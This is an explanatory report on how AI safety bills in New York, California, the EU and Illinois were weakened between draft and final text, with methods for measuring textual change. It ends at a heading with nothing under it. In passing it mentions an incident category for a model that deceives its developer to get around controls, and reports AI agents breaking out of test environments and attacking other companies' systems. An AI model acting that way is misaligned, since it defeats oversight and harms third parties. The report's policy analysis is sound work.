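# Measuring how AI laws weaken between first draft and final text

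## What dilution means and how a bill changes before it becomes law

Bills on artificial intelligence tend to change a good deal between the first draft and the text that takes effect. Critics often call the result watered down, while sponsors may still count it as a win, and both can point to real edits. One small example is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which sets safety rules for companies that train the largest AI models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which both chambers passed in June 2025, let the attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first violation. A second bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that text and set a $1 million ceiling instead.

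A fine protects the public mainly by deterring companies, so how much the law lost when its fine was cut from $10 million to $1 million depends on how many companies would obey it at the higher amount but not at the lower one. If there are none, the cut hardly weakens the law. The same rewrite also tightened other parts of the law. The disasters it aims to prevent now start at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, down from a hundred in the earlier bill. The headline of City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reflects both kinds of change.

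### Dilution, baseline and retained value

*Dilution* means that the enacted text can be expected to achieve the law's stated aim less fully than an earlier text would have. Not every change dilutes a law. Correcting a wrong cross-reference does not, and deleting a duty that no company could carry out may leave the law as effective as before, or more so. Calling a law diluted therefore requires an argument, usually about single provisions. A *provision* is one separable rule, such as a duty to report incidents within a set time.

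The *baseline* is whatever stands on the other side of the comparison: an earlier text, or the situation with no law at all. Once an analyst has picked an earlier text, the size of the dilution becomes a ratio, the *retained value*:

retained value = expected risk reduction of the enacted law ÷ expected risk reduction of the baseline text

H₀ is the expected harm with no law, H₁ is the expected harm under the baseline text, and H₂ is the expected harm under the enacted law. The retained value is (H₀ − H₂) ÷ (H₀ − H₁). In an invented example, expected harm is 100 units with no law, 80 under the baseline text and 85 under the enacted law. The baseline text would have removed 20 units and the enacted law removes 15, so the retained value is 0.75.

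The ratio exceeds 1 when the amendments improved the bill. It falls below zero when the enacted law leaves people worse off than no law would, for example by shielding companies from stricter rules elsewhere. If the baseline text would have done very little, the denominator is close to zero and tiny differences change the ratio greatly. If the baseline is "no law", the denominator is exactly zero and only the difference H₀ − H₂ makes sense. That difference is also useful when the ratio is defined, because a law that keeps three quarters of a trivial bill's effect protects fewer people than one that keeps a third of a strong bill's effect.

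Nobody can observe these three quantities, because they are forecasts about rare disasters, and at least one concerns a situation that never came about. If H₂ in the example could lie anywhere from 82 to 92, the retained value could lie anywhere from 0.9 to 0.4. A retained value is therefore a judgement expressed as a number, and it is usually more honest to report a range than a single figure.

Whether a bill appears to have weakened can depend on which draft is the baseline, even before anyone estimates harm. The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March, capped a first fine at 5 percent of what the developer had spent on computing to train its largest models. The $10 million ceiling in the June version was lower than that for developers that had spent more than $200 million and higher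 for those that had spent less.

The March text also required a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, lists the audit among the provisions the governor's rewrite dropped. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) places the removal in an earlier amendment, before the bill passed, and the June text has no audit requirement. Cooley's list is therefore accurate on this point only as a comparison with the March text.

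### Kinds of change and ways to measure them

Edits weaken a bill in roughly three ways. They can remove a provision, as when New York's rewrite dropped the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They can keep a provision but exempt someone from it, as the rewrite did for the Empire AI consortium, a public-private research partnership. Or they can keep both the duty and who it covers but reduce the penalty for violating it, as the rewrite did with the fine.

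A new definition can work as an exemption even if the bill doesn't call it one. New York's sponsors wanted spending on computing to decide which companies the law covers, but the final deal uses a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. City & State New York points out that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors and earn little or nothing.

An analyst can quantify such changes by measuring the text, the legal duty or the effect on risk. *Edit distance* measures the change in text as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one version into the other. A *strictness score* measures the duty by giving a provision a number, under a written coding scheme, for how much it demands and of whom. Retained value is meant to capture the effect on risk.

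These measures can disagree badly. Cutting the first fine from $10 million to $1 million takes the replacement of a single word, "ten" by "one", in a statute several pages long. By edit distance it barely registers. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident shows the opposite pattern, because the legislature repealed and rewrote the whole article around it and yet the deadline came through intact. (What counts as an incident did change, which a reader who checked only the deadline would miss.)

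### Which models the laws cover

A *foundation model* is a model that can serve many purposes. New York's amended act defines it as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The final EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing.

In the US state laws, a *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than a stated amount of computation, usually 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under New York's June 2025 bill, the computing also had to cost more than $100 million, a condition that the amended act dropped.

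A *compute threshold* is a line of this sort, set by the number of operations used to train a model. Legislators like it because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* records the EU's threshold as 10^25, a tenth of the American figure. Under the AI Act, models above that threshold are presumed to belong in the stricter *systemic-risk tier*. Arda's *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) argues that the EU's criteria for that tier are still set too high.

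### How the text changes in New York and California

Apart from the governor's budget, only legislators and standing committees can introduce a bill in New York, according to a citizens' guide from the New York State Senate. The bill then goes to a committee, which can send it on, amend it or reject it. When it reaches the full chamber, the sponsor can still submit changes, and any senator can propose amendments from the floor. Each amended version keeps the bill's number and gains a letter, A for the first amendment and B for the second, which makes the bill's early history easy to follow. The New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* calls these versions "prints". The RAISE Act began as S. 6953, was amended twice in committee and passed as S. 6953-B.

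Both chambers have to pass the same text. If New York's Senate and Assembly pass different versions, a conference committee with five members from each can work out a joint one. In California, the first house either accepts the second house's amendments or negotiates a single version with it in conference, according to Housing California's *Lifecycle of a Bill*.

The bill then goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Two thirds of each house can override a veto in either state, but New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) calls an override "unheard of in Albany". A governor who dislikes a bill is therefore in a strong position to negotiate. California's SB 1047 ended at this stage when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to Mondaq.

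New York governors have another option, the *chapter amendment*. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide by an open-government advocacy group, describes how it works. The governor signs a bill on condition that the legislature later passes a second bill changing it. The change may fix a drafting error, address a complaint from the agency running the program, or gut the bill. The negotiations are closed to the public, and the deal is apparently informal. Until the governor signs the second bill, the original is the law.

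In 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed 140 of the 856 bills that the legislature passed and negotiated amendments to another 88, or about one in ten, according to New York Focus. The RAISE Act was not unusual in being amended this way, though the rate doesn't measure how much a typical amendment changes a bill. Some amendments are slight, such as Reinvent Albany's example of a bill on state contracts whose threshold for review rose from $85,000 to $125,000.

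The amendment to the RAISE Act made much deeper changes. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, but it reached the governor only in December (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). Hochul opened the talks with a text nearly identical to SB 53, which California had adopted that autumn, and the legislators bargained some of their own provisions back in. She signed the original bill on 19 December, the day Axios published *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), and the amendment on 27 March 2026.

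The original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, around 19 March, so on paper the $10 million ceiling seems to have been in force for about a week.

### How the text changes in the European Union

The European Commission normally proposes EU laws. The Council of the European Union's *The ordinary legislative procedure* explains the steps that follow. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and the European Parliament each examine the proposal and may amend it. It becomes law when both agree on an identical text. In the Council, national experts examine the technical points and ambassadors handle the political ones. The Council may then adopt a *general approach*, a political statement that gives Parliament an early idea of the governments' position. Parliament usually bases its own position on a committee report.

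At this point there are three EU texts, because the general approach and Parliament's position are separate revisions of the Commission's proposal. In New York, each print replaces the last. An analyst measuring how much the final EU law lost can start from any of the three EU texts, and the answers may well differ.

The three institutions then settle on one text in a *trilogue*, a closed negotiation among their representatives. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing by Parliament's research service, describes the working paper for these talks, the four-column document. Three columns hold the institutions' positions, and the last holds any compromise wording they have provisionally agreed. Negotiators revise the document constantly. The number of meetings and much of their conduct depend more on custom than on written rules.

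Trilogues have become the usual way to agree on a bill. Del Monte counts 973 meetings in the parliamentary term from 2019 to 2024, when the institutions adopted 86 percent of proposals at first reading. Members of Parliament may still propose amendments to a trilogue deal, but any that passed would force a new negotiation with the Council, so the agreed text is close to final.

In both Brussels and Albany, the last large round of rewriting happens in private. The public record shows the text before and after, but gives only a partial account of who asked for each change and why.

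### The main measures and their dates

The debate about dilution in AI law mostly concerns five pieces of legislation. The newest is from Illinois, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. The dates for the EU's legislative steps come from the Council of the European Union and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024).

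| Measure | Place | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | Commission proposal, 21 April 2021; Council general approach, 6 December 2022; Parliament position, 14 June 2023; political agreement, December 2023; formal adoption, May 2024 |
| SB 1047 | California | Governor's veto, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | California | Governor's signature, September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 |
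| RAISE Act | New York | Introduction, 27 March 2025; passage, 12 June 2025; governor's signature, 19 December 2025; amendment, 27 March 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | Illinois | Governor's signature, 6 July 2026 |

A law can change again after it is enacted. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the first substantive amendment to the EU's AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the deadlines for many high-risk systems. A further bill in the New York State Senate would add rules on third-party verifiers to the state's RAISE Act.

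## Three judgements on the AI laws that passed

People who followed these bills mostly agree on which words changed but disagree about how much protection was lost. Some think the amendments removed most of it, while others think the enacted laws keep the core of the bills and give later legislatures something to build on. Governors Kathy Hochul and Gavin Newsom, who had the final decision in New York and California, thought the bills they received were vague or poorly targeted. On that view, most of the changes fixed flaws.

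People who think the laws lost a lot would put the retained-value ratio low, and people who think the changes repaired the drafts would put it near 1 or above. People who think the final laws have a core worth keeping rarely discuss the ratio, because they compare each law with having no law. None of the three groups gives a number.

Much of the argument concerns two California bills by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to switch those models off. After Newsom vetoed it, Wiener wrote SB 53, which requires less. The largest companies must publish their safety plans and report any *critical safety incident*, as the law defines it, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's amended RAISE Act reuses most of SB 53's text.

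### "Post-disaster documentation"

The San Francisco Public Press, a local newsroom, makes the most detailed case that the amendments did serious damage. Its reporter Jason Winshell followed both states' bills, partly on a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. He wrote that late edits turned SB 53 from "an early warning system into an exercise in post-disaster documentation", and that New York then copied the change.

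His main example is the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 made companies report thefts that could lead to safety risks. An amendment on 5 September limited the duty to thefts that result in injury or death, the San Francisco Public Press reported that month. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that someone with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies risks to human survival, said theft should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it causes the injuries. The final wording lets a company stay silent between the theft and the misuse, when a warning is most useful.

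This seems right about theft, but not about every kind of incident. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists four kinds of critical safety incident in New York's amended act. Three require harm to have happened. The other requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Winshell mentions an exception for catastrophic risk but doubts it will help much, since a company would have to predict the scale of a disaster correctly before the duty applied.

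Critics also object that late edits to SB 53 removed third-party audits, in which an outside body checks whether a company follows its own safety plan. The edits narrowed whistleblower protection to employees in critical safety roles, leaving out contractors. Companies may black out trade secrets in their published plans, and the state has no authority to see what they removed. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* treats these as one pattern, in which each edit closed off a way for outsiders to learn of a problem early.

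David Dayen, executive editor of the magazine The American Prospect, described Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act as "gutting" it. He objected to her incident rules, to replacing a safety "protocol" with a "framework" describing a developer's general approach, and to dropping the ban on releasing unsafe models. But he was writing in December 2025 about her opening offer, and the enacted text is stronger. The sponsors won back the 72-hour reporting deadline. The maximum fine is now $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million for any violation in her draft, though the law still doesn't ban releasing unsafe models.

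Another complaint, perhaps a more damaging one, is that SB 53 sets no minimum for what safety plans must contain. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant, and could drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found the same gap a year later, with no California law setting a standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

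The complaint that SB 53 sets no minimum standard is sound, but it is a poor argument that *amendments* weakened the bill. Even in July 2025, when the bill was at its strongest, it had companies write their own rules. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that had just added audits, said so in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The audits would have checked whether a company kept its promises, however modest. The lack of a minimum standard counts as a weakening only when SB 53 is compared with SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act.

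Critics said much the same about SB 1047 a year earlier. Eleveld and Jaisimha, founders of a nonprofit called the Transparency Coalition, wrote in *California SB 1047* (2024) that the tech lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They objected mainly that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before something went wrong, which they compared to holding an oil driller to account only after the spill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes the final bill a little differently, with liability for imminent threats to public safety as well as for harm.

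The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog only partly belongs in this camp. Its article *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, by Justin Kloczko, has a harsh headline but says SB 1047 came out with "a little less teeth" and its framework intact. The group still supported the bill.

Critics also point to the long record of lobbying. The Public Press reports that Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, campaigned over the RAISE Act. When Winshell asked Wiener's staff who had wanted particular late edits to SB 53, a spokesperson replied that they were "unable to answer". Given the lobbying, companies probably wanted these edits and got many of them. The lobbying is weaker evidence of how the edits affected risk, since companies also lobby against rules that are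 expensive and useless.

### "Merely a first step"

Senator Scott Wiener himself called SB 53 "very light touch". In a hearing on 11 September 2025, he told a Republican colleague who was worried about innovation that doing nothing would endanger innovation more, because a disaster would provoke a harsh reaction. The list of achievements in his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* starts with the nation's first transparency requirements for safety plans on the most advanced models and includes whistleblower protections.

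Woodside calls transparency rules "evidence-generating policy". He argues that because nobody yet knows what harms AI will cause, an early law should make companies disclose what they know so that legislators can write better-targeted rules later. On this view, it is a mistake to judge SB 53 by how many dangerous acts it forbids.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, develops the same idea at length. It argues that policymakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait leave society exposed. In its view, SB 53 eases this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies check what they claim. The report calls the law "a critical first step" and says policymakers should not stop there. It also credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois.

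One of the report's contributors is now at Anthropic, a member of its advisory group is at OpenAI, and two other contributors have moved to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Another works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These jobs don't refute the argument, but few of the contributors are detached from its subject.

If the purpose of a law is to produce evidence, as this theory holds, then cutting what companies must report undermines that purpose. The theft of a model that has not yet hurt anyone is the kind of evidence a legislature would want, but SB 53 no longer requires companies to report it. The bill also lost its audits, which were the "verify" part of "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues come close to conceding this problem when they list better incident reporting and a stronger system of outside assessment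 among the things California still has to build.

The sponsors in New York claimed more for their law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) quotes Senator Andrew Gounardes saying that they had passed "the strongest law in the country". His co-sponsor Alex Bores said they had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" but "merely a first step". They had grounds for these claims. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they reasonably believe that one has happened, while California gives 15 days. New York's law also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and the department can write binding rules. California's agency has no such broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

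Both men had reasons to present the outcome as a victory. Bores was running for Congress, and Leading the Future was attacking him over this bill. Gounardes was franker in January 2026, when he told the Public Press that he was "happy where we ended" but wanted to return to the issue, and that Hochul's office would not see the sponsors' point of view on California's approach. His spokesman said that they had drafted the original rule on stolen weights to close a loophole. Gounardes accepted California's version in the final deal, though he agrees with the critics on that provision.

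The Institute for Law & AI argues that if modest laws on frontier models fail, the likely result is worse law or none, and that both are very bad when the aim is to prevent mass casualties. It was defending the RAISE Act before the rewrite, when the act still required "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks. Its argument supports passing a weaker law over passing nothing, but it doesn't show how much a governor can cut before the law is barely better than none.

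Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, gave Wiener's office technical help and then became the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. Critics can say that Anthropic helped shape the law until it was comfortable with it, while supporters can say that no other route was open, given that Newsom had vetoed the previous bill after 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI now endorses the three states' shared framework as the basis for a national standard. A regulated company's endorsement is some evidence that the law burdens it little, but the law could still improve safety if the duties that companies find easy to meet are useful ones.

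### "Without adequate specificity"

In her memo on signing the RAISE Act, which Berman and Oberfield quote, Hochul objected that the bill placed wide-ranging duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She wrote that she and the legislature had therefore agreed on "certain clarifications". Her complaint has substance, because under the June bill the attorney general could sue a company whose safeguards were not "appropriate", and the company could not be sure beforehand which safeguards would satisfy a court.

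The amended act does give more detail about what a large developer's framework must address. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the requirements includes the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the mitigations to apply before release, the use of outside evaluators and the protection of unreleased weights. A lawyer can check a document against that list. But the amendments also dropped the duty to be reasonably safe, so they did more than clarify the original rule. Vagueness can't explain the smaller fine either, since the original $10 million was already a specific number. Berman and Oberfield, both practising lawyers, concluded that the amendments had "dampened considerably" the law's reach.

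Dayen reports that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the industry association Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Supporters of the bill held one too, which raised nearly $250,000 according to the Public Press. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward reducing "patchwork policy". Consistent laws benefit companies that work in several states, which is a reason to make the laws match but doesn't show that either text was defective.

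In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. Carnegie Endowment (2025) later raised a similar concern about smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

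If this was the defect, SB 53 did not fix it. The law that Newsom signed a year later still selects companies by computation and revenue, and still leaves out the smaller models he had warned about. The provisions dropped between the two bills were mostly liability and the duty to be able to shut a model down, which have little to do with who the law covers. SB 53 did more to meet his demand for an empirical basis. He commissioned a group of experts, and the law follows much of their report, though it omits third-party audits, one of their leading recommendations. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he presented the vetoed bill as a possible threat to that lead.

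The European version of this argument goes further. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models. Its central claim, according to TechInformed, which drew on a Reuters report, is that the dangers lie in how people apply AI systems and not "in the technology itself". If so, binding rules for the models themselves are misdirected, and removing them corrects the law. The governments opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which Euractiv (2023) reported would at first carry no sanctions.

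The claim about application is plausible for a model that screens job applicants, because the harm depends on how an employer uses it. It is weaker for a model whose weights are stolen, or one that evades its developer's control, because the danger exists before anyone chooses an application. The three governments also had an industrial interest, and Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributes their position to pressure from domestic AI companies. It adds that the Commission's compromise text kept stricter rules for more powerful models but weakened the regulation overall.

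John Bailey's defence of the enacted American laws doesn't depend on any flaw in the earlier drafts. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), his report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that legislators were right to begin by requiring transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology. This is close to Woodside's position, and someone who accepts it could see the cuts either as repairs or as losses worth accepting. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited scope but objects that companies must file quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments even when nothing has changed, so the reports could become a formality that hides the real warnings. The Public Press, coming from the other direction, also fears paperwork that prevents nothing.

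### Where the three judgements part

Some of the disagreement would disappear if everyone compared SB 53 with the same baseline. The Public Press compares the enacted law with the July 2025 text, the strongest version. Earlier that month, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the amendments that made the bill a transparency law, so the enacted law is an expansion of the early June text. ZwillGen, a law firm, compares it with SB 1047 and finds many rules missing, including shutdown capability and penalties tied to computing cost. Wiener's allies compare SB 53 with having no law.

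Deciding what counts as repair is harder. Hochul called her changes "clarifications", while the Public Press called the same text a wholesale rewrite. One useful test is whether the drafters could have fixed the stated defect without weakening the law's requirements. New York could have defined "unreasonable risk" more precisely and kept the ban on releasing models that posed it.

People who agree that a change weakened a law may still disagree about whether it matters, because they disagree about which provisions reduce risk, and nobody has yet measured this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept most of the risk reduction if it comes from published safety plans, but lost most of it if it comes from early warnings, outside audits or the power to stop a release.

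The critics disagree about fines. The Public Press calculates that $1 million for an event that kills or injures 50 people comes to $20,000 a person, and compares this with the five covered companies' combined market value of nearly $5.7 trillion. Tsalidis, otherwise a critic, thinks that even a low fine sends a message and that companies would have "absolutely no reason to comply" without one. A company should weigh the *expected penalty*, which is the fine multiplied by the probability that the state discovers and punishes a violation, rather than the size of the fine alone.

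Vague wording draws criticism from both sides. Hochul found the duties in the legislature's bill too vague to enforce fairly, while Americans for Responsible Innovation finds SB 53's duties so open that a company could meet them by promising nothing. New York's negotiators evidently thought that single words mattered, since they changed the governor's draft to make developers describe in "detail" how they will "handle" risks, rather than how they will "approach" them. Bailey's argument favors open wording, because a precise rule about today's models may be useless for next year's.

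The last dispute is about whether weak laws lead to strong ones. Eleveld and Jaisimha feared that legislators would decide that a diluted SB 1047 "took care of all that" and do nothing more. Bores expected the opposite. Illinois has since passed a similar law with an audit requirement, and Newsom's position has changed considerably. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), issued in September, he described SB 53's requirements as a baseline and asked for stronger ones. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revives the "kill switch" from the bill he vetoed. The resulting proposals, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include safety standards set by the state, mandatory outside testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown.

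Those are recommendations so far. They also followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Kuang describes Newsom as a likely presidential contender in 2028. It is hard to know how much of his change of mind was due to SB 53 and how much to alarm over the incidents.

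## Measuring how much of a text changed

People who judge enacted AI laws often start from an impression of how much each text changed from its draft. A program can measure that change instead, and analysts who use the same counting rule will get the same number. Political scientists have run such counts on thousands of laws, mostly to find out which institutions get what they want. The counts are also useful for AI bills, though they don't measure how much a law was weakened.

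### Edit distance on one sentence

Suppose a bill contains the invented duty "Developers must report thefts" and the legislature amends it to "Developers may report harmful thefts". The edit distance is 2, because the shortest way from one sentence to the other is to replace "must" with "may" and insert "harmful". Anyone can see that in a sentence of four words. For a whole statute, a program needs a systematic way to find the smallest number, and the usual one, the Levenshtein algorithm, fills in a grid:

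| | (start) | Developers | may | report | harmful | thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Developers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| must | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| report | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| thefts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The old sentence runs down the side of the table and the new one across the top. Each cell holds the fewest edits that turn the old words down to that row into the new words up to that column. To fill a cell, the program calculates a total from each of three neighbouring cells and keeps the lowest. Moving from the cell above deletes an old word, and moving from the left inserts a new one. Each adds 1. Moving diagonally from the upper left adds nothing if the two words are the same and 1 if one replaces the other. Where "must" meets "may", the three totals are 2, 2 and 1, so the cell gets 1.

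The bottom right cell gives the answer for the whole sentence. The program can also retrace its route from there to the start and list the edits, so an analyst can check each one.

Studies weight edits differently. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (Hermansson and Cross, 2016) gives a replacement a weight of 2 in the Levenshtein algorithm, the same as a deletion plus an insertion, so the distance here is 3. Edit distances from two studies are therefore comparable only if the weights match.

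### Moved paragraphs

The Levenshtein algorithm cannot record a move. If a drafter moves a 100-word paragraph from the start of a bill to the end, the algorithm counts 100 deletions and 100 insertions, although the law still requires the same things.

Hermansson and Cross wrote a program called DocuToads to deal with this. It also builds a grid, but it marks every place where a word in one version matches a word in the other and records the length of the unbroken run of matches so far. Unchanged text appears as a diagonal line of rising numbers, and a moved paragraph appears as the same kind of line, shifted sideways. The program then works back through the grid from the end of both texts to find the route with the fewest edits. It can jump to a shifted line, counting the jump as one edit. It ignores runs of about five words or fewer, because otherwise every repeated "the" might look like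 a move, and it lets each word match only one word in the other text.

The Levenshtein algorithm and DocuToads can give very different counts. Levenshtein counted 1,768 edits between the Council's and the European Parliament's rival versions of a 1998 act on Socrates, an EU education programme, while DocuToads counted 396. Drafters had, among other things, moved a list of possible actions from one article to the next and reshuffled parts of the preamble. The two programs disagreed substantially on only 4 of the 60 pairs of texts.

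To test whether the counts reflect substantive change, Hermansson and Cross compared them with the work of two other political scientists, who had read 20 EU laws and marked 525 substantive amendments by hand. The DocuToads distances accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the number of amendments between pairs of texts, and the Levenshtein distances for 73 percent. Hermansson and Cross then examined the 100 articles on which DocuToads and the readers disagreed most. In 31, the readers had counted a small change of wording as an amendment, and in 15 they had missed a substantive change that DocuToads detected.

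The measured amount of change depends heavily on the unit counted. In 66 German bills, the number of words changed explained only 26 percent of the variation in the number of articles that human coders had marked as amended. Some articles changed by several thousand words and still counted as one amended article.

### How much bills usually change

A raw count of edits grows with the length of the bill, so comparing bills requires a share. Dixon and Jones (2018), in *Mapping Mutations in Legislation*, adapted one from genetics, where researchers calculate how far two stretches of DNA differ. Their unit is the printed line, which they think is closest to what a legislator actually reads:

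share changed = (lines deleted + lines added) ÷ (lines deleted + lines added + lines unchanged)

If an amendment deletes 10 lines, adds 12 and leaves 78 alone, the share of lines changed is (10 + 12) ÷ (10 + 12 + 78), or 22 percent. This measure is higher than many readers would expect because it counts a line with one changed word as both a deleted line and an added line. Changing one word in each of 10 lines of an 88-line bill affects about 11 percent of its lines, but the formula gives 20 ÷ 98, or about 20 percent.

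Dixon and Jones applied the formula to the first and final versions of 56 British government bills from three sessions of Parliament. On average, 20 percent of lines changed in 2008–09 under a Labour government, 32 percent in 2012–13 under a coalition, and 42 percent in 2015–16 under the Conservatives. More than half the lines changed in 18 percent of the bills, and the average bill grew by over 40 percent. The figures leave out bills with fewer than 200 lines, most of which passed without any amendment.

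Dixon and Jones's explanation is that weaker governments have to concede more. The Conservatives of 2015–16 had a majority of only about 12 seats, and in the statistical model each extra seat is associated with a fall of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points in the share of text changed. This evidence is thin because the 56 bills cover only three different majorities. The coalition's bills also changed more than Labour's, even though its majority was larger, at 76 seats to 66. They call their results "only indicative".

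The more useful finding for AI bills is how much bills ordinarily change. About a third of the lines in these British bills changed, even though professional drafters wrote them for governments that could win votes. Dixon and Jones cite a study of five other European legislatures in which 30 to 35 percent of sub-articles changed. An AI bill with a third of its text altered has therefore changed by a normal amount.

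Studies of EU laws usually compare the Commission's proposal with the adopted text. In *First Mover Advantage*, an early conference paper, Cross and Hermansson compared the two article by article, using Levenshtein distance, for all proposals from 1999 to 2012. In their published study, *Legislative amendments and informal politics in the European Union* (2017), they concluded that the amount of change depends on the proposal itself and on the formal and informal setting of the negotiations. Proposals changed more under co-decision, in which Parliament and the Council must agree on the text, than under consultation, in which Parliament gives only an opinion. They also changed more when the institutions had negotiated informally in trilogues.

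The finding on trilogues would matter for the AI Act, which went through one, but it seems to come from how the study grouped the laws. Laloux, in *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations*, points out that about a fifth of EU proposals meet no disagreement, so the institutions adopt them almost unchanged and without negotiating. Earlier studies grouped these proposals with laws that went through the full formal procedure, which made formal negotiation appear to change proposals less than it does.

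Laloux reproduced the original result with 684 laws from 1999 to 2009 and again with 1,192 laws from 1999 to 2016. In the larger sample, trilogue laws changed 0.12 more than laws adopted at second reading, on a scale from 0 (nothing changed) to 1. When he put the uncontested proposals in a separate group, trilogue laws changed 0.04 less than laws adopted at second reading. Pierce (2023), in *Trilogues in EU Legislation*, used DocuToads and also found neither more nor fewer changes in trilogue files.

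Complexity is a better supported explanation. Pierce found more changes in complex texts. Rauh, in *One agenda-setter or many*, measured 2,237 Commission proposals over 23 years and found that simpler ones were more likely to remain unchanged, as were those that involved Parliament less or came from a more experienced department. The AI Act was a long, technical proposal in which Parliament had a full say, so it would probably have changed a good deal however the institutions had negotiated it.

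Most of these EU studies compare only the Commission's proposal with the final law. In *A New Research Agenda*, Tacea (2021) built a dataset that also covers the stages in between, for 529 EU procedures on justice and home affairs that began between 1998 and 2017. For each procedure, she compares the final text with the Commission's proposal, Parliament's reports, the Council's position and, where there were trilogues, the negotiators' working documents. She gives each stage a similarity index from 0 to 100 percent.

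In one of her examples, a law on temporary protection for people who arrive in a mass influx, the Council ignored several of Parliament's substantive amendments, including one that gave protected people access to the territory and another that strengthened their right to family reunification. Parliament's version was still 86 percent similar to the final text, and the Commission's proposal was 87 percent similar, because both shared most of their other words with the final law. The index therefore makes Parliament seem about as successful as the Commission.

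### New York's rewrite in numbers

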